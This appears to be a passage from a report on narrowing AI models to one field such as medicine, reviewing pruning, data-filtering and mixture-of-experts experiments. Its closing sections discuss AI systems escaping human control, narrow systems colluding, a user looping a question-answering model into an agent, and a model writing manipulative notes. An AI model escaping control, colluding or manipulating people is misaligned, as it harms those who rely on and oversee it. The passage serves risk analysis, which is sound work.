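The restriction to open fields matters because AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGeometry do expert work without processing any English. Within open fields, cases like the diabetic patient with failing eyesight strongly suggest that expertise draws on general abilities. It is less clear how much else a narrowed model must keep besides those abilities. The patient's case doesn't require the ability to write software, for example, and if a model uses separate circuits to reason about different fields, a developer might need to keep only the medical ones. To find out, researchers have to narrow a model and test it on other subjects.

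### What existing specialists keep

Some recent specialist models have kept nearly all their general ability. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) describes a medical model tuned from Google's general model Gemma 4. On a hard set of health questions, tuning raised its score for seeking missing context, as a doctor does when questioning a patient, from 22.9 to 47.3. Its scores on six general tests changed by at most about three points. It became slightly worse at following instructions and calling software functions, and slightly better at graduate-level science questions. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026), researchers tuned a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to judge scientific papers, and its average score on five general tests fell by 0.22 points.

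These results show that a specialized model can keep its general ability, but they don't show that it needs that ability for its specialized task. Both teams treated a loss of general ability as a fault to check for, so neither tested how much a model could lose and still perform that task.

Goedel-Prover-V2 lost much more general capability. It writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, and its developers trained it from the general model Qwen3-32B on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training raised the share of problems it solved within 32 attempts on one standard test from 14% to 84%, but its accuracy at calling software functions fell from 89.4% to almost zero.

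A model can evidently write good proofs without being able to call functions. But further training can sometimes restore skills that seem lost. Training on 100 examples of searching a library of theorems brought the model's accuracy in calling unrelated functions back to 83.8%. Being able to search also raised its success rate on a second set of mathematics problems from 21.5% to 25.8%, so the lost ability was useful within the field too.

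### Galactica

Training a model on one field from the start does not guarantee narrow abilities either. *Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that Meta trained from scratch on 106 billion tokens. Scientific papers supplied 83% of these, and most of the rest came from code, reference works and scientific databases, with only 1% from filtered web pages. The researchers meant to trade generality for better performance in science.

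The largest version of Galactica, with 120 billion parameters, averaged 45.3% on 57 tasks that mostly had nothing to do with science, such as spotting anachronisms and interpreting metaphors. Two general models with about 175 billion parameters each, OPT and BLOOM, averaged 42.6% and 42.2%.

Taylor and colleagues called Galactica's lead over OPT and BLOOM surprising and suggested that their carefully chosen text was of higher quality than the web text behind the other two models. But better general models already existed. DeepMind's Chinchilla beat Galactica on most high-school subjects in their own comparison, including biology by 80% to 69%. Galactica's lead is therefore weak evidence that scientific text is good general training, but it does show that such text can teach a model a lot besides science.

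In scientific papers, clinical notes and court judgments, people explain causes, compare alternatives and argue for conclusions, mostly in ordinary prose. A medical model trained on real medical writing would therefore probably be closer in breadth to Galactica than to Mini-Enedina, which was trained only on templated problems.

### Cutting a network down to one skill

If every skill had its own neurons, a developer could easily narrow a model by deleting the neurons for everything else. Michaud and colleagues tested this on small networks that had learned two unrelated families of parity tasks, each with three simple tasks and one that combined them. They pruned as many neurons from each network as they could while still being able to restore one of the combined tasks with a little retraining.

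After brief retraining, the pruned networks could often recover some of the other combined task as well. The retraining was too short to teach either task from scratch, so part of what the network had learned for the unwanted task must have survived pruning. The result depended on each network's random initialization. In some networks, the two tasks were separate enough that pruning for one permanently removed the other.

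The researchers then found a way to separate the tasks. Before pruning, they trained the network further on the wanted task while penalising it for using its neurons:

total = error on the wanted task + λ × Σ √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …)

The θs are the strengths of one neuron's connections, and the sum runs over all the neurons. For example, a neuron with two connections of strength 3 and 4 adds 5λ to the total. Training lowers the total by weakening any neuron that does little for the wanted task, until it has almost no effect. After this training, Michaud and colleagues could delete more neurons without losing the wanted task, and they could not recover the unwanted one at any level of pruning. The tasks had apparently been entangled because nothing in the original training favored separating them.

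Michaud and colleagues' work on a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B, is less informative about what remains. Random pruning worked about as well as targeted pruning, perhaps because the model's knowledge of Python was spread across the whole network, or perhaps because retraining repaired either kind of damage. The penalty was also less useful here, since pruning and then retraining was more efficient. They tested these models only on Python, so their results don't show whether the pruned versions could still answer questions about history or medicine.

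A study of a much larger model does include such tests. DeepSeek-R1 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each layer contains many small subnetworks, confusingly called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Dong, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Specific Pruning of Large Mixture-of-Experts Models with Few-shot Demonstrations*, gave the model 25 sample problems from one field and measured how much each of the 256 subnetworks in a layer contributed. They kept the top 128 in each layer, deleted the others and did no retraining. The table gives the percentage scores of three such versions:

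| Test | Full model | Mathematics version | Coding version | Science version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 77.1 | 79.2 | 38.0 | 64.6 |
| Programming | 63.3 | 46.1 | 61.1 | 53.6 |
| Graduate-level science | 70.9 | 46.9 | 39.9 | 70.1 |
| Medical exam | 92.7 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 75.9 |
| Finance exam | 82.1 | 58.2 | 53.0 | 57.5 |
| Operating a computer | 40.5 | 3.5 | 16.0 | 4.2 |

Each version did about as well as the full model in its own field and much worse in most others. The mathematics version lost half its score on the medical exam and nearly all its ability to operate a computer. When Dong and colleagues instead chose the 128 subnetworks to suit all the fields together, the model scored 91.2% on the medical exam and 75.9% in mathematics. The mathematics version therefore did badly at medicine because it had kept the wrong subnetworks, not because it had kept too few.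 This suggests that a large model's skills are at least partly separable.

This is the best evidence against the argument that useful models must stay general, but it has two important limits. The mathematics version was still far from narrow, since it solved nearly half the programming problems and scored 46% on the medical exam, well above chance. Competition mathematics is also not an open field, because each problem states everything a solver needs. Dong and colleagues also made a medical version, which scored 91.7% on the medical exam, but they compared only the mathematics, coding and science versions across fields. Even if the medical version did badly elsewhere, its exam score would not show that it could still advise a patient whose problem depended on everyday facts.

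When Dong and colleagues kept only a quarter of R1's subnetworks, the mathematics version scored 73%, while the medical version fell to 27%. Medicine might need more of the network than mathematics does, but DeepSeek-V3, a closely related model that does not reason at length before answering, fell only from 88% to 85% on the medical exam after the same cut. The researchers suspect that pruning damages reasoning models' ability to write long answers, which would explain R1's low medical score even if medicine does not need more of the network.

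How developers train a model also affects how separable its skills are. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) compared two mixture-of-experts models with 14 billion parameters each, trained on the same text. In the standard model, each token could use any subnetwork. In the other, all the tokens in a document had to share a limited pool of subnetworks, which could differ between documents. In that second model, documents about health came to use similar subnetworks to one another, as did documents about politics, although nobody had labelled the documents by subject. The standard model's subnetworks instead specialised in things like prepositions and proper names.

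With only the most relevant quarter of its subnetworks, the standard model lost about 10 points on exam questions in a given field, and the modified one lost about 1. Choosing the subnetworks with Dong and colleagues' method did not prevent the standard model's drop. These scores measure each subset only in its own field, so they don't show how much it could still do in others. The models were also weak before narrowing, scoring about 43% on an exam where guessing gives 25%. Still, Wang and colleagues found that the separation in the modified model reduced the full model's performance only slightly, so developers who wanted to make narrowing easier could prepare for it from the beginning.

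In both models, the early layers showed little division by subject, and one subnetwork in each layer processed every token. A subset of the network for medicine would therefore include parts that the model also uses for law and football. It is not clear from these experiments whether those parts handle mostly grammar or also some reasoning.

### Removing one field and keeping only one

Experiments on filtering training data provide further evidence that fields can be separated. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train models with every ability except medicine. They chose medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each training document, using the words on both sides to distinguish, for example, a biological virus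 from a computer virus. One version of the method prevented the model from learning to predict the marked tokens, and another also blanked them out.

With medical tokens blanked out of its training data, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Discarding whole medical documents was much less effective, equivalent to training an unfiltered model with about 1/30 of the computing power. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, and one generated the false statement "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Token filtering made the models slightly worse at biology, but Rathi and Radford saw no noticeable loss in other sciences or in non-scientific subjects.

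Narrowing might reduce general capability more in a more capable model. A model with 1.8 billion parameters has little advanced ability to lose, and a stricter filter made smaller models worse at everything. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering out text related to biological weapons, reports a similar trade-off. Filtering in several stages generally did less harm to general knowledge than filtering in one, but it removed slightly less of the dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford also warn that a much larger model might learn a forbidden subject from the few passages the filter misses.

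Even if a model loses little when a developer removes medicine from its training data, it may lose much more when the developer keeps only medicine. Suppose a model learns from twenty fields, all of which give it practice in ruling out explanations. If the developer removes medicine, the other nineteen still teach that skill, so the model loses little except medical knowledge. If the developer instead removes the other nineteen, the model loses a great many facts, but medicine alone may provide enough practice for it to still reason. Because a skill that every field uses can survive both kinds of removal, successful filtering shows that the knowledge of one field is separable, but not that a developer can remove general reasoning and keep a model that is good at medicine.

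Filtering mistakes also do more harm when the aim is to keep only one field than when it is to remove one. A filter meant to remove medicine will delete some harmless sentences about biology, but the model can learn the same material from other documents. If the filter is instead meant to keep only medicine, it might delete a grocer's description of licorice tea or a remark about how hard it is to read small print. The model may then have nowhere else to learn these things, and nobody will notice the gap until a patient's case depends on it.

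Testing is harder too. A regulator can check whether a model has lost its medical knowledge by giving it medical exams. Checking that it has lost everything except its medical knowledge would require exams in every other subject, as well as tests of how well it uses documents about subjects it wasn't trained on.

Dong and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 in mathematics, programming and science. When they deleted only the subnetworks that ranked highly for one field and neither of the others, the model's score fell by 7 to 12 points in that field and by no more than about 2 in the other two. When they kept only the half of the subnetworks that suited one field, the scores in the other two fell by 10 to 39 points. The second test deleted more of the network, so the comparison is uneven. But the model still scored 67% in competition mathematics without the subnetworks that ranked highly only for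 mathematics, so much of its mathematical ability must depend on subnetworks that also rank highly for programming or science.

### Which remaining abilities matter

A narrowed model may still be able to use language, recall facts, reason, plan, and act. Each of these abilities matters for different risks, so a single score for "general capability" would hide these differences.

Facts seem to be the easiest to remove, and removing them should help most against misuse that requires specialised knowledge, such as making a biological weapon. But narrowing a model to medicine is a poor way to remove them, because some of the most dangerous facts are medical. In this respect, a general model that had never learned virology could be safer than a model that had learned only medicine. A user might also supply the missing facts in the prompt. Rathi and Radford cite evidence that filtering out whole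 documents does not protect against this, and they recommend combining filtering with other safeguards.

A model needs reasoning to use such documents, so reasoning matters for almost every kind of misuse. It is also probably the hardest ability to remove from a useful specialist. Dong and colleagues think the subnetworks that several fields share are linked to general reasoning, and in the OLMo 2 experiment, logical reasoning survived an edit that removed most of the model's memorised passages.

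Language matters most for fraud, deception and political manipulation. A medical adviser has to notice when a patient is embarrassed, explain a frightening result and persuade someone to take an unpleasant medicine. The same skills would help someone swindle the patient. Narrowing therefore offers little protection against these misuses, because removing the model's understanding of people would also make it a worse adviser. A model that reads only scans or heart tracings does not have this problem.

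The ability to plan and act matters most for the fear that AI systems could escape human control. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a system needs three properties to pose this danger: intelligence, which includes both knowledge and reasoning; goals it pursues; and ways of affecting the world. They think eliminating any one of these would prevent most such risks. Narrowing limits intelligence, and they suggest doing it by training a system on limited data for a specific task or by distilling it from a general model, with medical systems and self-driving cars as examples.

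Bengio and colleagues write only that people might be able to operate narrow agents safely if the limits on their abilities made the risk small enough, and they warn that several narrow systems could collude. Their proposal also depends on limited data producing limited intelligence, which does not always happen, as Galactica shows. Distillation has a similar weakness, because a student model that learns to imitate a general model's medical advice might also learn much of the reasoning behind it.

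The available tests are somewhat encouraging about whether narrowing can remove the ability to plan and act. When Dong and colleagues narrowed DeepSeek-R1 to mathematics or science, it lost the ability to operate a computer more completely than any other ability, and Goedel-Prover-V2 almost entirely lost function calling. A medical adviser that only answers questions needs neither. But Goedel-Prover-V2 recovered quickly, which suggests that some of these losses are shallow. A model that no longer writes commands in the right format may still be able to work out what to do next.

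Someone could also supply the missing agency from outside the model. Bengio and colleagues describe this danger for their own proposed system, which would answer questions without pursuing goals. A user could write a program that repeatedly prompts the system for the next action an agent would take to achieve some aim, carries out that action, and returns the result to the system. The same method might work with a narrowed medical model that can still reason about other subjects.

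Bengio and colleagues therefore also recommend restricting a narrow agent's actions to its own field. For example, a hospital could let its model read records and draft notes for a doctor, but not send messages or run programs. This restriction would help even if narrowing had removed less general capability than the developer hoped, as long as the hospital controlled the computers running the model. The model could still write false or manipulative notes, so the doctor would have to check them.
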